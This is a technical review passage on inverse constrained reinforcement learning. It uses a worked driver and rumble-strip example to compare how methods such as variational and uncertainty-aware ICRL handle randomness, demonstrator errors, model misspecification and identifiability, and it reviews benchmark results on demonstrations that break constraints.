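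To calculate these probabilities in a larger world, they work backwards from the end of the task, as Bayesian ICRL does, but sum only over the actions that the constraint permits. This gives every state $x$ a value $V_C(x)$ under constraint $C$. To judge whether to add a new ban and move from $C$ to a stricter $C^+$, they compute

$$F(x)=e^{V_{C^+}(x)-V_C(x)} .$$

Each demonstration that starts in $x$ and obeys the new ban becomes $1/F(x)$ times as likely, so the best candidate has the smallest $F$ at the start. Without randomness, $F$ is the share of the demonstrator's predicted behaviour that the new ban would still allow. For the driver and the strip, $F$ is 0.119, which gives the earlier factor of 8.39 per long trip.

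McPherson and colleagues prove that the learner can compute $F$ for every candidate ban during the same backward pass that computes the values, so computation grows with problem size no faster than for Scobee and Sastry's method. They also note that human experts may not weigh risks by averages, and suggest that future work try risk-sensitive measures or models from psychology.

### A distribution for each score

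Causal entropy deals with random outcomes but doesn't measure how sure the learner should be about a constraint. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues includes a method that does, called variational ICRL. The network of Anwar and colleagues outputs one feasibility score for each action in each state. The variational ICRL network instead outputs two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, which define a Beta distribution over possible scores. A Beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and has the average $a/(a+b)$. With $a=b=1$ it is flat, so every score is equally plausible, which resembles copies that disagree. With $a=b=50$ the average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.05, which resembles copies that agree on 0.5.

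Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(\mathcal{D}\mid\zeta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\Vert\,p_0\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\zeta$ stands for the feasibility scores, $q$ is the learned distribution over them and $p_0$ is the distribution assumed beforehand. The likelihood term favours scores that explain the demonstrations, and the KL term keeps $q$ close to $p_0$. It therefore takes over the job of the term that pulled scores towards 1 in the earlier method, and it controls the spread of the scores as well as their size. When the learner trains its policy, it draws scores from $q$ and requires the policy to satisfy every constraint it has drawn. If an action has a high average score but a wide distribution, some draws will be low, so the policy tends to avoid it.

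In tests on simulated robots with deterministic movement, this caution often helped. A two-legged robot that was not allowed to go far backwards never broke the constraint with variational ICRL, but it did so in 40% of runs with a version that learns a single score. For a pole balanced on a cart, the rates were 39% and 73%. For a swimming robot, they were 59% and 88%, so even the better method broke the constraint in most runs. No method was best in every test. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the movements, the methods generally kept working until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1. Moderate noise reduced violations for two of the methods, because they learned stricter constraints. Variational ICRL was not the most robust of the four methods when the demonstrations contained violations.

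The spread of the Beta distribution is supposed to represent epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink as data accumulate, but the training formula gives reason to doubt that it does. The formula correctly sums the likelihood term over the recorded trajectories. To make training in small batches easier, Liu and colleagues also sum the KL term over the recorded state-action pairs, whereas an exact calculation would count the prior only once. If we copy each of the driver's twenty trips ten times, both terms grow tenfold and the best distribution does not change. Thirty crossings in 200 trips would therefore give the same spread as three in twenty. The spread can still show that the learner is less sure about one place than another, but a practitioner cannot simply read from it how far to trust a constraint. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and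 colleagues, 2024) is motivated by that need.

### Modelling both at once

Xu and Liu argue that causal entropy is sensitive only to aleatoric uncertainty, while a distribution over constraints is sensitive only to epistemic uncertainty. Their 2024 method, uncertainty-aware ICRL, has a separate component for each type of uncertainty.

The aleatoric component changes how the learner's own policy treats risk. A driver who knows that the road is icy may keep a metre away from the strip. If the learner's policy considers only average cost, it will drive closer than that, and because the driver never does, the learner will infer that the extra metre is forbidden too. Xu and Liu observe that human experts are often risk-averse and conclude that an agent needs a risk-sensitive policy to reproduce such behaviour.

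The learner therefore predicts the whole distribution of future costs in each state, where earlier methods predict only the average. In the robot experiments, it represents this distribution by 64 quantiles and updates them with the rule

$$Z(s)\ \overset{d}{=}\ C(s,A)+\gamma\,Z(S'),$$

where $Z(s)$ is the random total of future costs from state $s$, $C(s,A)$ is the next cost and $S'$ is the next state. The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. The policy then has to keep a risk measure of $Z$ within the budget.

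They use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose a route has a cost of 10 with probability 0.05 and no cost otherwise. Its mean cost is 0.5. The worst quarter of outcomes includes every case where the cost is 10, so the average over that quarter is $0.05\times 10/0.25=2$. With a budget of 1, the route would be accepted if the limit applied to the mean but rejected if it applied to the average over the worst quarter.

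The choice of $\alpha$ strongly affects the risk. Xu and Liu set it to 0.25 for two of their five simulated robots and to 0.95 for the other three. By their definition, 0.95 leaves out only the best 5% of outcomes. The route in the example would then have a risk of 0.53, hardly more than its mean, so the policies for those three robots were close to risk-neutral.

The epistemic component deals with trajectories unlike any in the data. Xu and Liu get several outputs from one network by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that each random pattern acts as a separate copy. They also add a term to the training objective to keep the mutual information between the copies low on unfamiliar trajectories.

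Mutual information can fall whether or not the copies have learned anything. Two copies at 0.01 and 0.99 could both move to 0.99 because new data showed the action to be feasible. They could also both move to 0.5 without learning anything, which would also bring the mutual information to zero. Xu and Liu argue that the entropy of the average doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so they drop it from the objective and keep only the copies' own entropy, which training increases. On its own, that term pushes the copies toward 0.5, which makes ignorance look like randomness. Any learning therefore depends on extra data.

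Collecting more demonstrations may be impossible, so Xu and Liu generate them. Their generator learns a flow, which works like water moving through a network of states. The amount that enters a state must equal the amount that leaves it, and the water drains out only at states where a recorded trajectory ended. If 3 units reach a junction, 2 leave to the left and 1 to the right, the generator turns left with probability 2/3. The whole method then works as follows:

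1. Train one generator on the demonstrations.
2. Improve the learner's policy under the current constraint, using the risk-sensitive limit.
3. Run the policy and train another generator on the trajectories it produces.
4. Generate extra trajectories with both generators. Label those from the demonstration generator as feasible and those from the policy generator as infeasible.
5. Update the constraint network on the recorded and generated trajectories together, and return to step 2 until the policy matches the demonstrations.

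### How well it worked

Xu and Liu first tested the method on three 7-by-7 grids, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a target without entering a forbidden cell. At each step, a random action replaced the agent's own with probability 0.01. The figures below are for grids 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Method | Violation rate | Feasible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware ICRL | 0.13, 0.09, 0.34 | 0.650, 0.683, 0.359 |
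| Plain ICRL | 0.53, 0.33, 0.63 | 0.244, 0.532, 0.033 |
| Variational ICRL | 0.35, 0.33, 0.45 | 0.537, 0.310, 0.051 |
| Binary classifier | 0.33, 0.19, 0.58 | 0.451, 0.716, 0.125 |

Uncertainty-aware ICRL had the lowest violation rate on every grid. On the second grid, a binary classifier trained to tell the demonstrations from the learner's own trajectories earned slightly more reward, but it broke the constraint twice as often.

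These are large improvements, but random actions can't explain most of the violations. Xu and Liu repeated the test with a random-action probability of 0.001. At that rate, even a 20-step route would include a random action on only 2% of runs, yet their method broke the constraint on 9%, 7% and 38% of runs, and plain ICRL did so on 36%, 27% and 73%. Most of these violations must come from errors in the learned constraints or policies. The grid results therefore show that the full method learns better, but not that its handling of randomness is the reason.

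The robot tests used stronger noise, added to every movement. On the two-legged robot, uncertainty-aware ICRL broke the constraint in 7% of runs, compared with 67% for plain ICRL, and earned five times the feasible reward. On the cart and pole, the rates were 52% and 93%. On the four-legged robot, uncertainty-aware ICRL earned the most reward but broke the constraint in 42% of runs, more than three of the four other methods, which ranged from 29% to 37%. All the methods did poorly on the swimming robot, where uncertainty-aware ICRL broke the constraint in 86% of runs. Each figure is an average over only four training runs.

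To test each component, Xu and Liu removed the risk measure from one version and the generated data from another. Each reduced version still did better than the earlier methods in most of the robot tasks. Generated data clearly helped on the three robots with the most complicated movements but made little difference on the swimmer and the cart and pole. Their explanation is that a fixed number of recordings leaves fewer gaps in a small space. In a grid world, the generated trajectories also led the learner to drop some unnecessary constraints that plain ICRL had inferred.

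To test the risk component by itself, the researchers gave the agents the true constraints. In most cases, agents that used the worst quarter of outcomes broke the constraints less often than agents that used the mean, though some became too cautious to earn much reward. This is the clearest evidence that the component handles random dynamics, but it applies only to control, since the agents did not have to infer the constraints.

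### Whose randomness?

Xu and Liu trace aleatoric uncertainty to the starting state, the environment's transitions and the policy the learner is training, but not to the demonstrator. For the demonstrator, they keep the usual Boltzmann likelihood with a feasibility score, so a finite penalty is still the only explanation for a violation. The survey of the field by Liu and colleagues has the same gap, since it classifies eighteen lines of work by whether the dynamics are random and whether the data cover the environment fully, but not by whether demonstrators comply. Liu and colleagues also describe a single entropy term as both modelling suboptimal behaviour and making policies robust to a random environment.

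A model of random dynamics can still explain some of the driver's crossings. If ice carries a careful driver onto the strip on 13% of journeys, there is a 49% chance of three or more crossings in twenty trips, so the learner need not suppose that the driver made a mistake or that the strip is open. If ice does this on only 1% of journeys, the chance falls to about one in a thousand, and some other explanation is more likely. The learner has to know how slippery the road is to make this comparison. Recording the steering as well as the car's position also helps, because it shows whether the driver turned towards the strip.

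Modelling the driver's lapses like ice, by assuming that the environment sometimes replaces the intended action with another, gives the right probabilities for the recorded trips. But it also makes the agent plan as though its own actions will be replaced in the same way. The agent will still face the ice when it drives, but not the driver's inattention. If it allows for lapses it will never have, it gives up reward unnecessarily, and with a strict enough limit on risk it may refuse to use a permitted road beside the strip.

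The generated data may make violations harder to handle. All twenty of the driver's trips end at the same destination, and the demonstration generator is rewarded only for reaching an endpoint that appears in the recordings, so the reward doesn't favour the seventeen long trips over the three crossings. The generator can therefore produce new crossings, which enter the training data labelled as feasible, and the share of crossings could exceed the original 15%. Forbidden states could also be labelled as feasible when every demonstrator complies, because a generated route to the right destination may pass through a forbidden state that no demonstrator entered.

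Xu and Liu's experiments vary the noise, the task and the number of constraints, but neither the main paper nor its five appendices reports a test with demonstrations that violate a constraint. The results support modelling random dynamics and missing data separately, but leave open whether doing so helps when the demonstrator breaks a constraint.

Using the wrong explanation for an error is also a concern. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the related problem of inferring rewards and conclude that a very slight mistake in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Constraints may be more or less sensitive than rewards, but a learner that attributes lapses to ice has made this kind of mistake, and a good fit to the recorded trips would not reveal it.

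### When the model of the road is wrong

A learner may also be wrong about the environment. Suppose every recording comes from a dry summer road and the agent has to drive in winter. The constraint learned in summer may leave too little room beside the strip. Neither more summer trips nor a model of the randomness in summer conditions will correct this.

*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) addresses such differences between the training environment and the one where the agent will act. It introduces an opponent, a second policy whose interference represents possible differences between the real and assumed dynamics. The two policies play a Markov game, a Markov decision process with more than one decision-maker. The learner trains a policy that stays safe despite the opponent, then adjusts the constraint so the resulting behaviour matches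 the demonstrations. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) had already used an opponent of adjustable strength to learn rewards.

The opponent is much more dangerous than ordinary noise. In McPherson and colleagues' grid world, noise gives each step beside a forbidden cell about a 1.4% chance of entering it. If an opponent controls one step in ten and always steers for the forbidden cell, the chance is 10% a step. Over ten such steps, the chance of at least one entry rises from 13% to 65%. An agent trained against this opponent will keep well away from forbidden cells, so a demonstrator who passes close to one will look surprisingly bold by comparison.

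This affects how the learner interprets violations, because it adjusts the constraint until its policy matches the demonstrations. If the assumed opponent is stronger than anything the demonstrator faced, the learner may loosen the constraint to explain the demonstrator's boldness. The 2024 method allows for demonstrators who always choose the best option ("hard" optimality) and for those who only favour better options ("soft" optimality). But soft optimality is the familiar Boltzmann account of mistakes, and the opponent represents errors in the model of the world, so the method still has no separate way to represent a driver's lapse.

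### Noise with a known bound

In the KKT methods, a single noisy recording could move the inferred limit. Chiu, Zhang and Chou (2025), in *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations*, reduce this problem by modelling the noise and the demonstrator's plan separately. Their demonstrator plans a path in advance and uses closed-loop control, correcting deviations along the way as a pilot does in gusty wind. The learner sees the control inputs and imperfect measurements, but not the plan.

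Chiu and colleagues assume that the disturbances stay within known bounds and that the demonstrator's plan obeys the constraint even under the worst disturbance within them. They recover the constraint in three steps:

1. Subtract consecutive recordings from each other. All the recordings follow the same plan, so the plan cancels out, and what remains shows how the demonstrator reacts to disturbances. The learner estimates these reactions by least squares.
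2. Remove the estimated reactions from the recordings and average the results to find the plan.
3. Apply the KKT conditions to the plan, with enough room added for the worst disturbance.

If the dynamics are linear and the recordings contain no transmission errors, the learner provably recovers the reactions and the plan exactly, provided the recordings are varied enough. This requires at least one more recording than the number of measurements in a single run. For example, a drone whose two position coordinates are measured at 30 moments needs at least 61 recordings. The learner then counts a new plan as safe only if it is safe under every constraint that the KKT conditions allow, so it never accepts a plan that the true constraint forbids. If there are transmission errors, the resulting errors in the recovered plan and reactions grow at most in proportion to the size of the transmission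 errors.

In simulations with 100 recordings per experiment, the method accurately recovered obstacles for simple vehicles and for drones, including for a nonlinear model that the exact-recovery proof doesn't cover. Chou, Ozay and Berenson's 2020 method, which assumes undisturbed and fully observed trajectories, failed to recover the obstacle in a direct comparison.

The one-dimensional example shows why the separation helps. Suppose the demonstrator wants to reach position 3, the true limit is 2.0, and disturbances move the final position by at most 0.2. A careful demonstrator plans to stop at 1.8, so the recordings scatter between 1.6 and 2.0. If there are enough recordings to average 1.8, the learner adds the bound of 0.2 and finds the limit at 2.0. The older KKT method would place the limit at the furthest position recorded.

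Suppose three of twenty demonstrators carelessly stop at 2.3 while the other seventeen still average 1.8. In a simplified version of the method without mid-course corrections, the estimated plan becomes 1.875 and the inferred limit 2.075. This limit is still too permissive, so the safety guarantee fails, but the error is far smaller than the 0.3 that results from requiring every recorded point to be permitted. The three recordings lie 0.425 beyond the estimated plan, more than twice the largest possible disturbance. A learner could use this as a check, because disturbances within the bound can't produce such a recording if all twenty demonstrators followed the same plan. Chiu and colleagues don't propose this check, since their demonstrators always comply. It also can't show whether the three were careless or knew that they were allowed to go further.

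## Whether data can tell an error from permission

More recordings of the same task often don't show whether a demonstrator carelessly went too far or knew that going further was allowed. Recordings of another task, where breaking the rule would bring a larger gain, can partly distinguish the two.

### Four explanations for the crossings

From three crossings in twenty trips, the learner can almost rule out the simplest explanation, that the strip is permitted and the driver cares only about reward, without knowing $\beta$. Under that explanation, the log-odds of crossing are $\beta\Delta$, which can't be negative when the short route has the higher reward. The lowest possible probability of crossing is therefore one half, at $\beta=0$. Even then, the driver would cross three times or fewer in only about one of every 800 sets of twenty trips.

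If the strip is forbidden, the driver may attach a penalty $w$ to crossing and make Boltzmann-rational errors, so the log-odds of crossing are $\beta(\Delta-w)$. Or the driver may comply except during lapses, which happen at a rate $\varepsilon$ regardless of the gain from crossing.

The driver may also be following a rule that tolerates some crossings. The soft constraints of Gaurav and colleagues, for example, limit only the average cost over all trips. If each crossing costs 1 and the budget is 0.15 per trip, a driver who maximises reward crosses on exactly 15% of trips, so none of the three crossings is an error. Crossing less often would give up reward, and crossing more often would exceed the budget.

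Yue, Li and Liu (2024) prove in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an expert's average cost must equal the budget if some action the expert never takes would earn more reward than the expert's own choice. But when an expert with such a budget switches between actions, as the driver does, the demonstrations determine only the average cost, not the cost of each action. With a budget of 0.15, crossing could cost 1 and the long route 0, or crossing could cost 0.66 and the long route 0.06. In both cases, the driver crosses on 15% of trips. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an expert with a positive budget always acts the same way in the same state.

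A budget can also lead a method to treat real mistakes as permitted. Gaurav and colleagues expect that their method, given suboptimal demonstrations, would learn a different constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal. If the driver's crossings were lapses, an agent trained this way would cross on purpose on 15% of its trips. The researchers' test on recordings of real motorway traffic would not reveal such a mistake, because they judge the learned limits on speed and following distance partly by how little these penalise the recorded states. This assumes that an expert's states are acceptable, which is doubtful if some of the recorded drivers were following too closely.

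### One crossing rate and two unknowns

Suppose that a much longer record of the same journey puts the driver's crossing rate at 4.7% rather than 15%. Three crossings in the first twenty trips were then a little unlucky, with a chance of about 7% for three or more. A rate of 4.7% means log-odds of −3, so the Boltzmann explanation requires

$$\beta(2-w)=-3,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w=2+\frac{3}{\beta}.$$

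Every positive $\beta$ has a matching penalty:

| $\beta$ | Penalty $w$ | Crossing rate at a gain of 2 | Crossing rate at a gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.7% | 95.3% |

A careless driver who strongly objects to crossing produces the same record as a careful driver who only slightly objects. Another million trips on this journey would let the learner estimate the 4.7% more precisely but would not help it choose a row. The choice matters because the drivers behave very differently once the short cut is worth 4 units.

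### A second journey

Now suppose that the learner also records the driver on a journey where the short cut is worth 4 units, and the driver crosses on 26.9% of those trips. The log-odds there are −1, so the two journeys together give

$$\beta(2-w)=-3,\qquad \beta(4-w)=-1.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $2\beta=2$, so $\beta=1$ and $w=5$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ is the rate at which the log-odds of crossing rise with the gain, and the penalty $w$ is the gain at which the driver would cross half the time.

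The new journey also distinguishes between some of the explanations. The following table uses $\beta = 1$ and fits every explanation except permission to the 4.7% from the original journey. The budget allows 4.7% separately on each kind of journey.

| Explanation | Gain of 2 | Gain of 4 | Gain of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 88.1% | 98.2% | almost 100% |
| Forbidden, with Boltzmann errors | 4.7% | 26.9% | 95.3% |
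| Forbidden, with lapses | 4.7% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Tolerated up to a budget | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The lapse model needs a lapse rate of 5.4% to fit the original journey, because a driver who has forgotten the rule still takes the long route on 12% of trips. When the gain doubles, that driver takes the long route on only 2% of trips, so the crossing rate rises slightly to 5.3%. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the lapse model predicts a crossing rate between 4.7% and 5.7% after the gain doubles.

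If the Boltzmann model is true, it takes about 12 trips on the 4-unit journey to favour it over the lapse model at odds of 20 to 1, which correspond to 3 nats. Each crossing adds 1.63 nats in its favour and each long trip subtracts 0.26, for an average gain of 0.25 nats a trip. If the lapse model is true, it takes about 19 trips to favour it at the same odds. These figures are averages, and results vary widely in such small samples. Three crossings in twelve trips give odds of only 13 to 1, while four give 84 to 1. A Boltzmann-rational driver has a 41% chance of crossing at least four times in twelve trips, and so of reaching 20 to 1. With forty trips, that chance rises to 88%.

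Estimating $\beta$ and $w$ takes more data than choosing between the two models. If the true $\beta$ is 1, the standard error of its estimate is roughly 0.6 with 20 trips on each journey and about 0.18 with 200. With 20 trips, there is also a 38% chance that none of those on the 2-unit journey includes a crossing, in which case the simple calculation fails.

Lapses and a budget are much harder to tell apart, because 5.3% and 4.7% are so close that reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 9,400 trips. Mixing the two kinds of journey distinguishes them better if a single budget covers both. A forgetful driver crosses about equally often on each kind, while a driver with a budget crosses mostly on the trips where crossing has the greater benefit. With equal numbers of both journeys and $\beta=1$, the driver with a budget crosses on 1.2% of the 2-unit trips and 8.3% of the 4-unit trips.

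A fixed penalty of 6.4 predicts the same pair of rates. To tell a budget from a penalty, the learner needs records in which the mix of trips changes. If every trip is worth 4 units, the crossing rate falls to 4.7% under the budget but stays at 8.3% under the penalty.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The learner has to know the driver's own rewards. Suppose the learner values the better short cut at 4 units, but it is worth only 3 to the driver. The true log-odds on that journey are then −2 instead of −1. The learner calculates $\beta=0.5$ and $w=8$ instead of the correct values, 1 and 5, and cannot detect the mistake from the record.

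The penalty also has to stay the same across journeys. If the 4-unit journey passes a school, the driver may attach a penalty of 7 instead of 5 to crossing there, which makes the log-odds −3 on both journeys. A driver who carefully weighs trade-offs and is more cautious near children then behaves exactly like one with a budget, and almost exactly like one who lapses at a steady rate.

The learner can make the opposite mistake if the lapse rate rises with the gain from crossing. Large gains often come with time pressure, and people in a hurry are easily distracted. A driver whose lapse rate rises from 5.4% to 27.4% on the 4-unit journey crosses on 26.9% of those trips, as the Boltzmann model predicts. The learner would infer that this driver crosses deliberately when it is worthwhile, although every crossing was a lapse.

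The order of the trips can help show whether the driver's chance of crossing stayed constant. If it did, three crossings in twenty trips are equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence, and the probability that they are the last three is one in 1,140. If the crossings do fall on the last three trips, a change is more likely. The authorities may have lifted the ban, or the driver may have learned that the markings no longer apply.

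A third value of the gain provides a better test, because some $\beta$ and $w$ will perfectly fit any two crossing rates that rise with the gain. With $w=5$, the driver should cross on half of the trips when the gain is 5, and a very different rate would count against the model. If the driver both lapses and makes Boltzmann errors, the model has three unknowns, so the learner needs three different gains to estimate them and a fourth to test the result.

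### A ban or a dislike

The learner cannot distinguish some explanations, however many journeys it records. Suppose that the strip is permitted, but the driver hates the rumble of the tyres on it and would give up 5 units to avoid the noise. The log-odds of crossing are $\beta(\Delta-5)$. They are the same if the strip is forbidden and the driver attaches a penalty of 5 to breaking the rule. Both explanations give every trip the same probability at every gain, so the Bayes factor is always 1 and the learner's beliefs never change. The two journeys measured how strongly the driver avoids the strip, but the likelihood does not depend on the reason.

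*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves a similar equivalence for constraints with a budget. It studies the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and infers the reward. The result holds when the demonstrator's choices include a suitable kind of randomness, such as Boltzmann rationality, and some policy stays strictly under the budget. A demonstrator who obeys the constraint then behaves exactly like an unconstrained one who maximises the reward minus a multiple of the cost.

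In one example, an agent chooses between actions worth 0 and 2. Without the constraint, it would pick the better action 88% of the time, but the constraint limits this to 75%. An unconstrained agent would behave identically if the better action were worth only 1.1. When the limit is removed, the original agent goes back to 88%, while an agent trained on the learned reward of 1.1 stays at 75%.

This equivalence holds only within a single task, because the multiple of the cost depends on the task. If the driver has a separate budget of 4.7% for each journey, the multiple is 5 when the gain is 2 units and 7 when it is 4. A fixed dislike can match only one of these journeys. Varying the gain can therefore distinguish a dislike from a budget, but not from a ban with a fixed penalty.

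A budget and a penalty match less closely when the demonstrator never makes mistakes. A perfect reward maximiser with a budget of 0.15 crosses on 15% of trips. Without the budget, this behaviour is optimal only if the penalty for crossing is exactly 2, equal to the gain. The two routes are then worth the same, so every crossing rate is optimal and the penalty gives no reason to expect 15% in particular.

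Demonstrations of many different tasks help rule out reasons for avoiding something that apply to only one task. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations from several tasks to keep the learner from forbidding too much. Its example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If the driver avoids the strip only on the way to the station, the reason is probably specific to that journey. But a driver who hates the noise may avoid the strip on every journey, so a dislike can also look like a shared constraint.

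Recording different drivers may help more. Anwar and colleagues note that all vehicles must obey the same speed limit, whereas personal dislikes vary. If fifty drivers avoid the rumble strip, including some in lorries whose cabs are too loud for the rumble to matter, a rule explains this better than a dislike of the noise. The evidence is still indirect, because people also share many dislikes.

A method can also try to separate the task from everything else. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits an expert's overall reward into a task reward and a remainder, which it treats as a soft constraint and reuses in new tasks. This helps produce similar behaviour there, but the remainder would probably include a driver's dislike of noise as well as any rule about the strip.

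To break the tie, the learner needs outside knowledge about what rules and preferences can depend on. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the learner can identify the reward exactly if the designer limits the possible rewards so that none can imitate the effect of a constraint. Similarly, if rules depend only on markings and the driver's dislikes depend only on the road surface, the learner can look at how the driver treats smooth roads with markings and rough roads without them. But the demonstrations can't confirm that rules and dislikes depend only on those features.

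### Folding the constraint into the reward

If a constraint and a penalty explain the demonstrations equally well, learning a penalty may seem sufficient. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning solves three nested problems, in which the learner adjusts a cost function, a multiplier that sets how much the cost counts, and a policy. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that the learner can drop the multiplier if it is free to scale the cost function up or down, because scaling the cost has the same effect as changing the multiplier. Inferring a constraint then becomes a form of inferring a reward. The paper's simpler method matched or outperformed earlier ones on simulated control tasks.

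*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares this approach, which adds a learned correction to the known reward, with ICRL, which keeps an explicit cost function. Learning the correction takes fewer samples. The proven upper limit on the number of samples is higher for ICRL by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or about 11 at the discount factor of 0.7 that the researchers use in their grid worlds. ICRL needs the extra samples to estimate how much reward the expert passed up. Its limit also rises when some of the passed-up rewards were small, because small amounts are hard to distinguish from zero.

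The disadvantage appears when the learner moves to a new environment. In one of the paper's examples, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a reward of 10. The direct route passes through a forbidden cell, and the expert goes around it. The learner gives that cell a correction of −3, which lowers the value of the direct route to 1.9, below the detour's 2.4. Any correction below −2.5 would explain the expert's behaviour equally well, so the demonstrations set a minimum size for the correction but no maximum. In a new version of the grid, the reward is 20 and some moves are random. The corrected values are 6.8 for the direct route and 4.0 for the detour, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell.

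The same pattern appeared in four larger grids, where the new environments had higher rewards and more random movement. The learned corrections led to violations, while policies trained with ICRL's cost functions learned to avoid them. In another test, the rule had a small positive budget and only the reward at the goal changed. The corrections stayed safe when that reward rose by 40% but failed when it rose by 60%. ICRL's cost functions were still safe when the reward doubled.

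Explicit costs can also fail when the budget is positive. Ignoring discounting, suppose that entering a state truly costs 1, the budget is 0.8 and the learner estimates the cost at 0.85. Both costs rule out a route that always enters the state. If the agent's movements become less reliable and the route enters the state only 90% of the time, the true expected cost is 0.9, which is still over budget. The learner's estimate falls to 0.765, which is within budget, so the agent takes the route.

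These comparisons assume an optimal expert, and the researchers leave suboptimal ones to future work. A hard ban can't explain the driver's crossings, but the designer could still impose one on the agent while using a penalty of 5 to model the driver. Chou and colleagues give a good example of when to use such a ban, a car that must avoid the scene of an accident whatever its task. But if the penalty reflected a dislike of noise, a ban would needlessly send an ambulance the long way round. The recordings support both designs equally, so the designer has to choose on other grounds, such as what the markings are likely to protect.

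### Clues within a single trip

The calculations so far treat each trip as one choice, but a full recording also shows what the driver did after entering the strip. Someone who strays onto it by mistake will often steer off at once, while someone who knows it is permitted has no need to hurry. Suppose that drivers leave within a second after 60% of mistaken entries and 10% of permitted ones. Each quick exit then multiplies the odds of a mistake by 6, and three of them multiply the odds by 216.

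The penalty model includes a version of this clue if the penalty applies to every step on the strip. With $\beta=1$ and $w=5$, each further step adds 5 nats of evidence for permission, so driving along the strip for four steps supports permission much more strongly than clipping it for one. A learner that assumes a hard ban treats the two cases the same.

A quick exit can mislead the learner because drivers may leave quickly for reasons other than correcting a mistake. They may be allowed to cross a bus lane to reach a turning but not to drive along it. A driver who breaks the rule on purpose may also keep the violation short to avoid being caught. If the strip is permitted but noisy, the driver leaves early to escape the noise, and when the dislike per step equals the penalty per step, the recordings are again equally probable under both explanations. In a car with automatic lane-keeping,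 the exit may reflect the car's software more than the driver's knowledge.

Slow exits cause the opposite error. A driver who has forgotten the rule has no reason to turn back and may follow the strip to its end. A driver who remembers halfway across may decide that carrying on is safer than stopping or reversing. In both cases the driver entered by mistake, but the trip looks like confident use of a permitted road.

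The figure of 216 also depends on the three exits being independent. If the strip is only a few metres wide where this driver always crosses, all three exits are quick for the same reason, and together they provide little more evidence than one. The learner can guard against this by checking how quickly the same driver leaves similar strips known to be permitted. If the driver leaves those just as quickly, the quick exits are not evidence of a mistake.

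## What experiments with violating demonstrations have found

The driver's trips show what a learner could infer from violations in principle. Testing what existing methods infer requires training them on demonstrations that break a known constraint, which Liu and colleagues did with simulated robots in their benchmark.

### The benchmark test

In the main task, a two-legged robot earns reward for the distance it covers at each of 1,000 time steps. The robot moves backwards more easily than forwards, but a constraint forbids positions below −3. Liu and colleagues trained an expert that obeyed the constraint, then made it take random actions while they recorded it. They produced three sets of demonstrations, in which 20%, 50% and 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. On each set they trained the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, the variational method, the binary classifier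 and the adversarial method, which adds the logarithm of a classifier's output directly to the reward.

Even when the demonstrations obeyed the constraint, the maximum-entropy method violated it in 40% of test runs and the binary classifier in 47%, while the adversarial method never did. As the share of violating demonstrations rose, violation rates increased and feasible rewards fell. The adversarial method and the binary classifier were affected most. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, although its performance dropped sharply when the share reached 80%. Liu and colleagues leave designing a robust method as an open challenge.

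The maximum-entropy method held up best in the sense that its results worsened the least, but they were poor to begin with. The paper presents the results as training curves and gives no final figures. Its appendix has the same kind of curves for a four-legged robot, a walker, a swimmer and a pole on a cart, but doesn't discuss them, so the written ranking covers only the first robot.

The driver's twenty trips suggest why the adversarial method is so fragile. If the driver crosses the strip on 15% of trips and the agent crosses on a fraction $p$, a perfect classifier gives a crossing the score

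$$\frac{0.15}{0.15+p}.$$

If the driver had never crossed, the score would be 0 and its logarithm would be an infinite penalty. Because the driver crossed three times, the penalty can't exceed 2.04, even if the agent crosses every time. The shortcut is worth 2 units, so the agent ends up crossing on about 98% of its trips. The maximum-entropy method doesn't cap the penalty, because each update lowers the score further as long as the agent crosses more often than the driver.

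### A second run with the same data

Hugessen and colleagues repeated the test on the two-legged robot in 2024, using the benchmark's violating demonstrations. Their simplified method subtracts a learned cost from the reward. It also penalises the square of that cost on demonstrated states, predicts future rewards and future costs with separate networks, and periodically resets part of the cost-predicting network so that it can adapt as the learned cost changes.

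The adversarial method obtained no feasible reward with any of the three sets. The simplified method and the maximum-entropy method both had violation rates near zero, even when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. An agent that copied those demonstrations exactly would have broken the constraint in 80% of runs. The simplified method obtained more reward than the maximum-entropy method, but the difference was statistically significant only when 20% of the demonstrations contained violations. The two methods also used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so the gain may not be due to the inference method.

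These results are hard to reconcile with the benchmark's, where the maximum-entropy method broke the constraint in 40% of runs after training on *compliant* demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues used the benchmark's own code and settings for that method. Part of the difference may come from how they averaged. They trained each method five times and reported the interquartile mean, which with five results drops the highest and the lowest. The reported rate could therefore be zero even if one training run in five produced a robot that always broke the constraint, a result that matters a great deal in a safety test.

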